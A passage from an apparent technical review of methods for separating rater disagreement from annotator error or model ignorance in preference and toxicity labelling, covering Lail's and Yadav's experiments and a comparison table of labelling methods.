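Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which did no better than choosing at random. But labelling the items with the fewest labels first worked about as well, and the difference of 0.7 is well within the margin of error. In the regression, the judge was about equally trustworthy on every item, so the method ranked items mostly by how many labels they had. Lail's planned main test, which used a closely related ranking, was inconclusive. The experiment supports the distinction between ignorance and disagreement, but it doesn't show that the judge's predictions help locate ignorance on real data.

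A reward model's predicted preference shares could take the place of the judge's in the same formula, though Lail didn't test this.

### Whether confidence tracks disagreement

Developers often use a model's probability to judge how contested an item is, expecting it to be near 50% where people are divided. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested this on 142,658 online comments, each labeled with the share of raters who called it toxic. The main model was a cheap commercial classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. The classifier is not a reward model, but the study has far more human votes to compare with than most preference datasets.

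When the closeness of the classifier's output to 50% was used to detect the quarter of comments that divided raters most, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The classifier was often very confident about sarcastic comments that split the raters. Yadav then used it to assess six narrower qualities, such as whether a comment was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity, and averaged its uncertainty across them. This raised the AUROC to 0.75.

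The improvement depended on the questions and the model. Three questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person gave only 0.52. The original six questions also gave 0.52 on a separate hate speech dataset. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the six questions helped the classifier and a general language model but made detection worse for three specialist toxicity models. Those three models' own confidence already tracked disagreement fairly well, at 0.65 to 0.77, and two of them had been trained on the same collection of comments. Developers therefore need to check any such signal against human votes on the kind of prompts they use.

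Disagreement among raters also doesn't always justify human review. In Yadav's main example, leaving a toxic comment up has a cost of 5, removing a harmless one has a cost of 1, and asking a person has a cost of 0.5. If the raters divide evenly, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, so asking a person saves nothing. If only a sixth of the raters call it toxic, either automatic action has an expected cost of about 0.83, so human review is the better choice. The classifier's own confidence selected comments for review better than the six questions did, but only because its probabilities were badly calibrated in a way that happened to suit these costs.

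Yadav acknowledges that the votes don't show whether raters split because a comment was subtle or because some of them made mistakes.

### Data requirements and blind spots

Of these methods, only VariErr's goes back to the same annotators, so it alone provides direct evidence of whether they stand by their labels.

| Method | Data it needs | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | Several labels per item, and many items per annotator | A shared minority view with individual error |
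| NUTMEG | The same, plus each annotator's group | Dissent within a group with carelessness, and a group's shared mistake with its values |
| VariErr | Explanations, and a second round with the same annotators | A change of mind with an error, and a lasting misconception with a valid view |
| Mean-and-variance reward models | Several labels per pair, with ties and strengths, or grades of single answers | Careless or unsettled answers with opposing values |
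| Ensembles | One label per pair is enough | A shared shortcut with knowledge, and disagreement that Bradley-Terry can't fit with a settled ranking |
| Lail's Dirichlet model | Predicted shares, and human labels on some of the items | Inconsistent annotators with divided ones |
| Yadav's narrower questions | No human labels to run, but many votes per item to check | Raters' mistakes with real disagreement |
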